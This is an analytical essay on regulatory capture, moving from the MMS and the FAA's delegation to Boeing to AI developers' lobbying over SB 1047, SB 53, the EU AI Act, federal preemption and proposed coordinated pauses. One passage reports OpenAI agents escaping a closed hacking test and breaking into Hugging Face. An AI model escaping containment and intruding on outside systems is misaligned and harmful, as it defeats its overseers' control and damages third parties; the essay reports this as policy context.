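The Interior Department began to break up the MMS within weeks of the disaster. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reported the co-chairs' complaint that the first reorganisation did not go far enough because every division still answered to the same senior official. The department later created separate bureaus for leasing and safety. But six years after the blowout, the CSB found that the new safety bureau still lacked direct data on whether the barriers worked.

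### The Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything, so the law allows it to authorise a manufacturer's employees to do much of the work. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the FAA in this way, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. An FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

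Boeing's 737 MAX had a new software system, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in September 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged the result potentially catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew this, but nobody told the agency. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that Boeing was making the system more powerful. In an internal survey that year, 39 per cent of the FAA's representatives at Boeing who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.

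Much of the MCAS story is about deception, and a regulator can be deceived without being captured. Other findings fit capture better. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected to a safety demand. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed, yet it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

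Congress also passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more, as manufacturers had wanted, and the president signed it three weeks before the first crash. A respectable argument for this was that American airlines had an excellent safety record under the existing system. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported that delegation was effective and that the FAA should keep it.

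The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress required the agency to approve each employee a manufacturer chose to act as an FAA representative, and prohibited managers from interfering with these employees. Congress still let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, because the agency would have needed far more engineers to do the work itself.

### Protection without capture

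Large, established drug companies tend to get approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faster than small, new ones. This would be a sign of capture under Stigler's method. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) shows mathematically that the same pattern could arise even if the regulator had no interest in helping any company.

In Carpenter's model, the agency learns how dangerous a drug is from trial results. Approving a dangerous drug damages the agency's reputation, and a later recall does not repair the damage, so the agency has reason to wait for more evidence. But patients want treatments, and delay also hurts the agency politically. The agency approves the drug when further evidence is no longer worth the wait.

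At the start of a review, the agency is uncertain about both the drug and the company's general standard of care. If the company has submitted many drugs before, the agency already knows a good deal about its standards. Let s be the agency's uncertainty at the start, measured as a variance, and let σ² be the amount of random noise in the trial results. After a review of length t, the remaining uncertainty is

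S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

Suppose s is 2 for an unknown company and 1.2 for a familiar one, σ² is 4, and t is in years. If both drugs look equally safe and the agency will approve them once S falls to 0.8, the familiar company waits one year and eight months and the unknown company waits three years. Carpenter's full model has no fixed cut-off, because the agency weighs its uncertainty against the estimated danger, but familiarity still shortens the wait.

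A familiar company can have an advantage even when its safety record is worse than average. The agency may approve its drug before an unknown company's drug with identical trial results, because the agency has less to learn about the familiar company. But a bad enough record outweighs the benefit of being known.

Large companies have two further advantages in the model. They tend to be the first to develop a drug for a disease, when patients have no other treatment and press hardest for approval. A later drug faces less urgent demand and may wait longer even if it is better. Delay also hurts a start-up with one product more than a company with many.

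The economist Olson found that companies with more employees and more applications received faster drug approvals between 1990 and 1992. Both familiarity and capture could explain that pattern. Studying politically powerful companies that had submitted few drugs could separate the two explanations, because familiarity would not help those companies. The two can also operate together, and Carpenter notes that familiarity may increase an advantage a company has already gained through influence.

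The distinction affects the remedy. Stricter rules on gifts and lobbying would do little for a new company whose only problem is that the regulator doesn't know it. Hiring more staff to review unfamiliar companies might help more.

### Which conditions recur, and does AI regulation have them?

Several of these agencies had to promote an industry as well as police it. This doesn't always lead to capture, but Carrigan found that American agencies combining regulation with other work performed worse on average, perhaps because the combination is hard to manage. AI regulation has a milder version of the problem in 2026. The EU's AI Office both supervises general-purpose models and supports AI innovation. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to a department that promotes the AI industry, though the institute has no licensing power that the department could misuse.

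The 737 MAX case centered on checks that the regulator had delegated to Boeing's representatives. Similar conflicts of interest can arise when companies pay for their own credit ratings or audits. Frontier AI developers do much of the safety testing on their own models. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but they don't need a government certificate before release. Their testers therefore have the same divided loyalties as Boeing's representatives, but usually no formal duty to act for a regulator.

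AI regulators also depend heavily on companies' data, as the MMS and the FAA did. Developers know how they trained a model and what their internal tests found, and outsiders may see only what the companies choose to publish. The British institute relies on companies' cooperation for access to unreleased models. The AI Office is in a stronger position because it can demand documents and evaluate models itself, but it needs enough skilled staff to know what to ask for. If it builds up that knowledge, it could start answering well-known developers faster than new ones, as Carpenter's familiarity effect would predict.

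These cases offer less evidence against funding a regulator through industry fees. The MMS collected large sums from oil companies, but the money belonged to the government, and inspectors' pay did not depend on how many permits they issued. Graham and Reilly recommended legally required fees as a remedy for the shortage of money. Fees are more dangerous if a company can withhold them or move to a more lenient regulator. The AI Office and the British institute largely avoid this problem because they depend on public budgets, although a government can cut those budgets.

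AI regulation also lacks the power to license new entrants, which mattered most in trucking and air travel. Neither the United States nor the EU requires a developer to obtain a licence before releasing a general-purpose model, so established developers can't use licence hearings to keep rivals out, as the airlines did. Expensive testing and reporting duties could still discourage new companies.

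## Do leading AI developers want strict rules that shut out rivals?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a licensing system, which AI regulation still lacks. He proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. He also told the senators that new laws should not hold back smaller companies, open-source models or small-scale research.

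Others in the industry suspected a plan to limit competition. In an essay that June, the investor Marc Andreessen borrowed Yandle's story of the bootleggers and Baptists. His bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from rules that protected them from start-ups. In October the computer scientist Andrew Ng told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman and the heads of two other laboratories of attempting regulatory capture. These critics had interests of their own, since Andreessen and Ng backed start-ups and Meta published open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

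Congress did not create the agency. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) repeats Andreessen's later claim that Biden administration officials told him to expect "two or three big companies working closely with the government" and advised him not to fund AI start-ups. If his account is accurate, it shows what some officials wanted, but not that OpenAI or any other company persuaded them.

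### How safety rules could keep rivals out

Much of the cost of complying with a safety rule is fixed. A developer needs lawyers, security engineers and a testing team whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose compliance costs every developer 20 million dollars a year. A developer with revenue of 20 billion dollars would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while one with revenue of 50 million would spend 40 per cent. The real gap would be narrower because large developers have more models to test, but they would still spend a smaller share of their revenue.

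OpenAI itself has argued that regulation burdens small firms more than large ones. In a 2025 letter, it warned California's governor about the burden of state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." A year later, it asked California for stricter rules (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

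A licence tied to the size of a model would cause delay as well as expense. A new company would need the government's permission just as it became a serious competitor, and would have no income from older models while it waited. New airlines faced the same problem at the Civil Aeronautics Board's hearings. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, predicted in August 2026 that federal testing before release would become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers queue for their licences.

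Open-weight developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, or monitor what users do with it, so a rule that required either would amount to a ban. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to letting makers of brand-name drugs design an approval process too expensive for generics.

Finally, the accusers raise an antitrust concern. Large developers spend heavily to stay ahead of each other, and they could all save money by agreeing to slow down. Such an agreement would probably collapse, as the railroads' pools did in the 1870s, if members could cheat in secret, but government-backed inspectors would make cheating harder.

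All of this could be true even if the developers are honest about the danger. In Yandle's story, the moral campaigners and the profiteers were different people, but Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) suggests that the same people fill both roles at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

### Sacks, Anthropic and the dispute of 2026

Anthropic supported California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. The following month Sacks, then at the White House, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026) and argued that its lobbying threatened American start-ups.

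The companies' requests grew stronger in 2026. In June, OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed a national framework based on the state laws. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in his company's dominance.

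In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 9 September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out the company's case for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wanted the requirements to apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, but not to start-ups. He also wrote that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that a federal framework should not entrench incumbents.

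Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) three days later. He argued that AI was now speeding up its own development, and that a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic adopted the first measure immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other frontier developers. He said some forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and needed government support. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026) describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver and reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and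 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours.

Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic and OpenAI should "go ahead" and slow down. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that the two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission to do so. If they insisted on their own regulatory framework first, he would see that as an attempt at regulatory capture. He also accused them of wanting an approval process that would override product liability, the duty to pay for harm a product causes.

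Townhall also published a column by the commentator Erick Erickson, who wrote that Claude had drafted nearly all of it. The column argues that audits suit Anthropic because their cost is fixed, while liability does not suit it because the cost grows with what a product does. But in a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei opposed any weakening of liability and wrote that obeying a new AI law should not protect a company from being sued. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the passage and agrees with it, although he thinks Anthropic's safety proposals are too easy to evade. Amodei may have been responding to the accusation, but a law that followed his position would not give Anthropic the trade that Sacks described.

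### Who wrote the bill?

By October, Anthropic was doing more than publishing essays. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the news outlet Politico had obtained a confidential bill the company had drafted. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big business does not need to capture regulations it created. That may be true of agency capture, but a law that a company wrote for itself at the public's expense would still be legislative capture. Carney's point is more useful as a guide to evidence. It is hard to prove that an agency has come to favour a company, but anyone with both texts can check how much of a company's draft ended up in a law. A close match would establish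 that the company had influence, though the law might still be a good one.

The main dispute over Anthropic's draft was about its threshold for a frontier model, which, like the EU's, is based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks objected that the draft set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. That is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ operations used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

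Amodei denied that he wanted to burden smaller companies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes him as writing that the regulation Anthropic had supported applied "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". This is a fair description of SB 53. It is less accurate for a bill with a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, unless the bill also exempts companies with low revenue.

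Another part of the draft fits the charge less well. It would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A company hoping to use this power against its rivals would presumably want it to be broad. Such a narrow power looks more like an attempt to protect Anthropic's own releases. Amodei's November essay asked for more, including power to block very capable models that lack adequate safeguards even if they pose no imminent danger.

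### Whom the enacted laws bind

The laws in force or due to take effect soon are much narrower than a licensing system. They combine compute and revenue thresholds in different ways.

| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million for the full duties | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
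| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵ operations | No minimum | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents |

In the invented example, the small developer with 50 million dollars of revenue would avoid the 20-million-dollar cost under a revenue threshold like California's. A developer that had just passed 500 million dollars would pay 4 per cent of its revenue. That might discourage some growth, but it is unlikely to keep anyone out of the business. In California, developers that pass the compute threshold with less revenue still have some lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model.

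The European law has no such exemption. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, whoever made it, though the developer can present evidence that it doesn't. It also frees many open-weight models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. If any of the three laws works as an entry barrier, it is probably this one. Yet the lobbying that Wei and colleagues heard about was for a higher threshold, which would cover fewer models.

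Another reply to the charge is that the cost of training already keeps most companies out, but a rough calculation shows that this depends on the threshold. Suppose a developer rents chips for 2 dollars an hour each, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations then costs about 14 million dollars, one with 10²⁶ about 140 million, and one with 10²⁷ about 1.4 billion, excluding staff and failed experiments. The 20-million-dollar compliance cost would add about 14 per cent to the cost of the 10²⁶ model but more than double the cost of the 10²⁵ model. Sacks's objection therefore has some merit against the draft bill, but would not against SB 53.

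Legislators could also lower the thresholds once a system for enforcing the law exists. Cheaper computing would have a similar effect even if nobody amended the law. If the price of computation halved every two years, the 140-million-dollar model would cost 35 million dollars after four years, and many more companies could afford to train a model above the compute threshold. A revenue threshold protects smaller companies better, because cheaper training does not by itself raise a company's revenue.

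Lehane wants obligations to depend on a model's capabilities, which could avoid relying on a compute threshold that goes out of date. But someone would have to decide how to measure capabilities and what level triggers the obligations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's June blueprint explained preemption of state law in far more detail than its threshold definitions or methods of measurement. Until a bill supplies those details, it is hard to check a promise to spare start-ups.

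Congress has enacted neither company's proposal. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change after January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. For now, the charge of entry-barrier capture in the United States is mostly about what developers want and have asked for. The state laws they support do little to shut out small rivals.

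### Would open-weight rivals lose most?

Revenue exemptions do not help every competitor. Meta, which has published open-weight models, earns far more than 500 million dollars a year. If the government could block the release of dangerous models, it might reasonably be stricter with open weights, since nobody can withdraw them later. Being stricter for that safety reason would also help companies that sell access to closed models. Lehane's promise to keep open-weight policy separate is therefore hard to apply to a frontier open-weight model.

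Chinese developers are a different case, because an American law on training would not bind them at home, and many of them publish their weights. Hot Air puts one such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less than a point behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. If American developers alone had to slow down, they would lose ground to these rivals. But Amodei has also backed tighter limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. These proposals, listed in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, would hurt Anthropic's cheapest competitors more directly than any testing rule. Amodei's stated reason is national security, which many American politicians with no stake in Anthropic also cite.

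### Do the incidents and pauses show good faith?

In 2023 the developers asked for rules against mostly hypothetical dangers. The Hugging Face attack gave them a reason that outsiders could examine. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's statement that the breach had also forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. OpenAI later paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls.

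Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company also paused new frontier releases until it got better at detecting misuse. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had caused the training delay and that he would extend it if work on security and alignment was unfinished.

A company that cared only about its lead would be reluctant to pause, so the pauses count in the developers' favour. But they are not strong evidence, because outsiders cannot see whether a delay had other causes. Sacks offered a commercial explanation: the companies could face huge claims if their models caused a serious cyberattack, and customers prefer models that behave predictably.

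His other argument, that companies worried about speed can simply slow down, assumes that the two leaders have little to fear from anyone else. Amodei thinks American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four new models between mid-October and late November, and says one of them ranks first on an index of coding ability. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down could lose customers and influence by doing so alone, so it would want a law that bound its competitors too.

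A company that wants safer AI and one that wants to burden its rivals would ask for the same law, so it is difficult to tell their motives apart. Anthropic, for example, now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on future models, with an exception for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked Congress to impose a longer wait on everyone, and suggested 60 to 90 days. Anthropic may be unable to wait longer on its own without falling behind its rivals, or it may see the longer wait as a burden that it will accept only if they must bear it too.

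### Slowing down together

Under American antitrust law, a company may slow its own research for almost any reason, but competitors that agree to do so together may violate the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead warns that this law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. He had argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that joint testing and shared safety information could reduce catastrophic risks, and that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating even when it would clearly be beneficial.

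The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that coordinating the pace of AI development would create a cartel that benefits Anthropic and other established companies. An ordinary cartel restricts output to raise prices. Developers that agreed to delay new models could still compete on the price of existing ones, but customers would wait longer for improvements, and each company could spend less on trying to overtake the others. An antitrust waiver limited to testing methods and security would carry little of this risk, while one that let companies agree on release dates would carry much more.

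Amodei's November proposal relies more on government. A public agency would set the safety requirements and could lengthen the waiting period, so competitors would not have to negotiate the pace in private. That partly answers the cartel objection, though the companies could still try to influence the agency. Some politicians think the plan is too lenient. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed banning AI that humans cannot control.

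The waiting period would also be an odd way to protect a leader. Amodei would apply it to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so a developer behind the frontier could keep using its own models for research while the leader waited, and might close up to three months of the gap. Some critics quoted by Hot Air accuse Anthropic of seeking this advantage, claiming that it has fallen behind and wants the others to wait. Sacks's accusation, by contrast, depends on Anthropic being ahead. The rule would protect the leaders only if it also covered smaller developers, who have less money to sustain them during the wait. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations could cover many of them.

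## Do AI companies want weak rules, or none?

Companies that ask Congress for binding rules have also lobbied to weaken, delay or block rules elsewhere. When such lobbying succeeds at the public's expense, it is corrosive capture. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules more than strict ones.

### OpenAI, Mistral and the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act set requirements for AI systems based on their use. It required almost nothing of spam filters, but "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, needed human oversight, record-keeping and other safeguards. By 2022 European lawmakers were considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk too, since customers could use them for almost anything.

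In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper arguing against this idea. Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and published it with *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote about its language model of the time. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions, and permission to make urgent safety updates without waiting for a new assessment.

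The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and no longer suggested that general-purpose systems were high-risk by nature. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. But ChatGPT had come out two months after OpenAI sent its paper, and lawmakers had become much more interested in powerful general-purpose models. The June version gave developers of these models some new duties, including risk assessments, and the final Act added stricter ones for models with systemic risk.

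The company also had a reasonable argument, since the developer of a language model cannot oversee every decision its customers make with it, and the draft law was about uses. The counter-argument is that a small company building a recruitment tool on GPT-3 could not inspect or repair the underlying model. OpenAI said officials had asked for its views. Microsoft and Google had made much the same case, so it is hard to say how much difference OpenAI's paper made.

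The argument returned in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for these models and the negotiations stalled. Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which Verfassungsblog (2023) took to mean lofty principles with no outside checks or sanctions. That reading is slightly unfair, because Agence Europe reported that companies would have had to publish technical information and the results of bias studies, that a European body would have drawn up guidelines, and that the three governments wanted leeway on sanctions rather than none at all.

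Critics blamed Mistral, a French AI start-up, and especially its adviser and shareholder Cédric O, who was France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* said he played a key role in turning the French government against the rules, and PYMNTS reported that a French senator, Catherine Morin-Desailly, made a similar accusation in parliament. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that tracks lobbying, claimed that Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" through their access to the French and German governments. It also found that 78 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests.

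The access seems real, but its effect is less certain. French governments had wanted European rivals to the American technology companies long before Mistral existed, so O may have been lobbying a government that already agreed. The three governments also lost the main argument. The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties for general-purpose models, although it let developers show compliance by following a code of practice.

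Lobbyists then turned to the code. Meyer (2025) reported that lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared the EU would water it down under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. According to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), the drafters diluted the code at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional.

### California's SB 1047

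California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, and legislators made several of them, including dropping a proposed new regulator and limiting the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic had asked for a weaker bill, but its qualified support may have helped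 it pass the legislature.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that thresholds based on cost and computing power would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would impose strict standards on even the basic functions of large ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold but omits SB 1047's requirements for annual audits and a shutdown capability. His stated objections therefore do not seem to fully explain the veto.

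Lobbying is one possible explanation for Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Another is that California depends heavily on the AI industry, which a governor would know without being lobbied. The bill's opponents also included Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and some well-known academics. After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts whose report emphasised transparency, as SB 53 does. The companies that opposed SB 1047 got the veto they wanted, but nobody has shown that Newsom would have signed the bill without their opposition.

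### Overriding the states

Many AI companies would prefer Congress to override state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Anthropic opposed the ban, and so did many state attorneys general and Republican governors. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. Supporters then tried to use a defence bill to override state AI laws, but failed in December.

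President Trump signed an executive order on the subject that month. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states and called for a draft law that Congress could pass. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as banning state AI regulation, but a president cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 still took effect in January 2026. The campaign for preemption has continued with support from super PACs (political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections), but so far it is better evidence of what companies want than of capture.

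The requests have also changed. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would replace state laws on frontier safety with national requirements, whereas the 2025 ban offered nothing in their place. Suppose that state laws prevent 100 million dollars of harm a year and cost companies 30 million in overlapping paperwork. A federal law that prevented the same harm with 5 million dollars of paperwork would leave society 25 million better off. Preemption with no federal rules would save the 30 million but bring back the 100 million of harm. A federal law with weak duties would fall in between, so the effect of preemption depends on what the federal law requires.

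Officials may also favour preemption for reasons of their own. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country will be safer if it removes safety oversight and so wins the AI race. Abiri thinks this belief is mistaken, but an official who fears that China will take the lead may want to deregulate whether or not a company asks. AI companies often encourage this fear, but under Carpenter and Moss's test, anyone alleging capture would have to show that the companies deliberately helped to create it.

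### Europe postpones its rules

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to "stop the clock" for two years. The Commission proposed a delay that November, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

One round of negotiations in spring 2026 ended without a deal. Much of the dispute was about AI in industrial products. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted to cut the rules for it, but The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* reports that the Social Democrats, his coalition partner, sent their European lawmakers a letter headed "VERY URGENT!" urging them to resist.

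The amendments entered into force in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they move the high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. They also tighten the law in one respect, by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

The companies got much of the delay they had asked for, but there was also a practical reason for it. European standards bodies had not finished writing the detailed technical standards that companies were supposed to rely on to meet the high-risk duties. Some governments had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. This does not entirely clear the industry, since companies' employees do much of the work on those standards. Birhane and colleagues cite an investigation by Corporate Europe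 Observatory into how large technology companies influence the standards, though influencing what a standard contains is different from deliberately making it late.

The delay did more for manufacturers, and for sellers of software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, than for frontier developers. Frontier developers' duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the delay did not suspend them. Job and loan applicants whom the software rejects will wait another 16 months for the Act's protections.

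### When safety research becomes an argument against law

Companies can also point to their own safety work as a reason to hold off legislation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, distinguish avoidance mechanisms, which put an activity beyond the reach of an existing rule, from change mechanisms, which influence the next rule. They borrow the distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how file-sharing networks responded to copyright law.

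Federated learning can be a way to avoid regulation. It trains a model on many people's devices, so their data never reaches a central server. This can protect privacy, but in 2021 Google told the EU that such techniques would make it difficult to show compliance with the draft AI Act's dataset requirements, or to give regulators direct access to the data. Google thought the privacy techniques should take priority. Regulators who agreed would have protected users' data from Google, but would have lost the means of checking what Google had done.

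Yew and Judge give tests of dangerous capabilities as one example of a change mechanism. A developer promises to add certain safeguards if a model's capabilities exceed a certain level. Companies present the tests as rigorous enough to support these voluntary promises, but too new to write into law. Amodei made the second argument in his 2024 letter on SB 1047, calling the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023, OpenAI had told the US government that the science was "nascent" and that officials should help it to mature. Yew and Judge see a loop in which companies and governments pay for more research, the research makes the voluntary system look more scientific, and binding rules then seem less necessary.

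They find something similar in open-source releases and in alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, citing its importance to innovation, and lawmakers granted a broad exemption. Companies can therefore benefit from calling a model "open-source" even if they have not released its training data. In alignment, Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" method has one model judge another's answers against written principles. An EU Parliament document described this as "compliance", a word that could make human oversight seem unnecessary.

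Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail to protect anyone, and they have little evidence about what legislators would otherwise have done. The open-source exemption is their closest match between a request and a result, but universities and volunteer programmers wanted it too. The companies' claim about testing may also be true. A law that requires developers to pass an unreliable test could give false assurance.

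The two claims about testing are compatible, since a test may be good enough to guide a company's own decisions but too crude to justify a fine. A company that believes this should be able to say what would make the science mature enough for law. If the company keeps changing its answer, the argument serves to delay regulation, whatever the company intended. Anthropic did move towards supporting legal requirements, later backing SB 53 and asking Congress for mandatory testing.

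### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding".

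Earlier promises of this kind have a poor reputation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assessed several AI governance systems on six dimensions. It rated the commitments that developers made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 "failing" on four dimensions and "strained" on the other two, and found their design the weakest in its sample. The companies decided what safety meant, tested themselves and interpreted the results. Competition also made the promises fragile, because a company that relaxed its standards gave the others a reason to follow. The 2026 accord improves on this by adding an outside auditor, though how much this helps depends largely on who chooses the auditor and who sees the findings.

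Self-policing displaces law if legislators who would otherwise have acted decide that they no longer need to. The accord has not clearly had this effect. Trump opposed strict rules before the companies signed, so the accord cannot be why he opposes them. At least two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted less regulation than they had publicly requested. The California and New York laws also survived. With SB 53, voluntary promises led to law, since several developers were publishing safety frameworks before it required them.

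The danger will be greater when Congress next considers preemption. If it overrides the state laws and treats the accord as a substitute, developers will have unenforceable duties instead of enforceable ones.

### Counting influence in the news

Birhane and colleagues tried to map corporate influence on AI regulation more systematically. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports, and the team combined their notes with earlier research on industries such as tobacco, oil and drugs. From this they compiled a list of 27 "mechanisms of capture" in five categories.

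| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who own shares in regulated companies, or move to jobs in them |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards without other interested groups, organising small firms to oppose a rule |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws, retaliating against whistleblowers |
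| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research, playing down harms, governments adopting the industry's framing |

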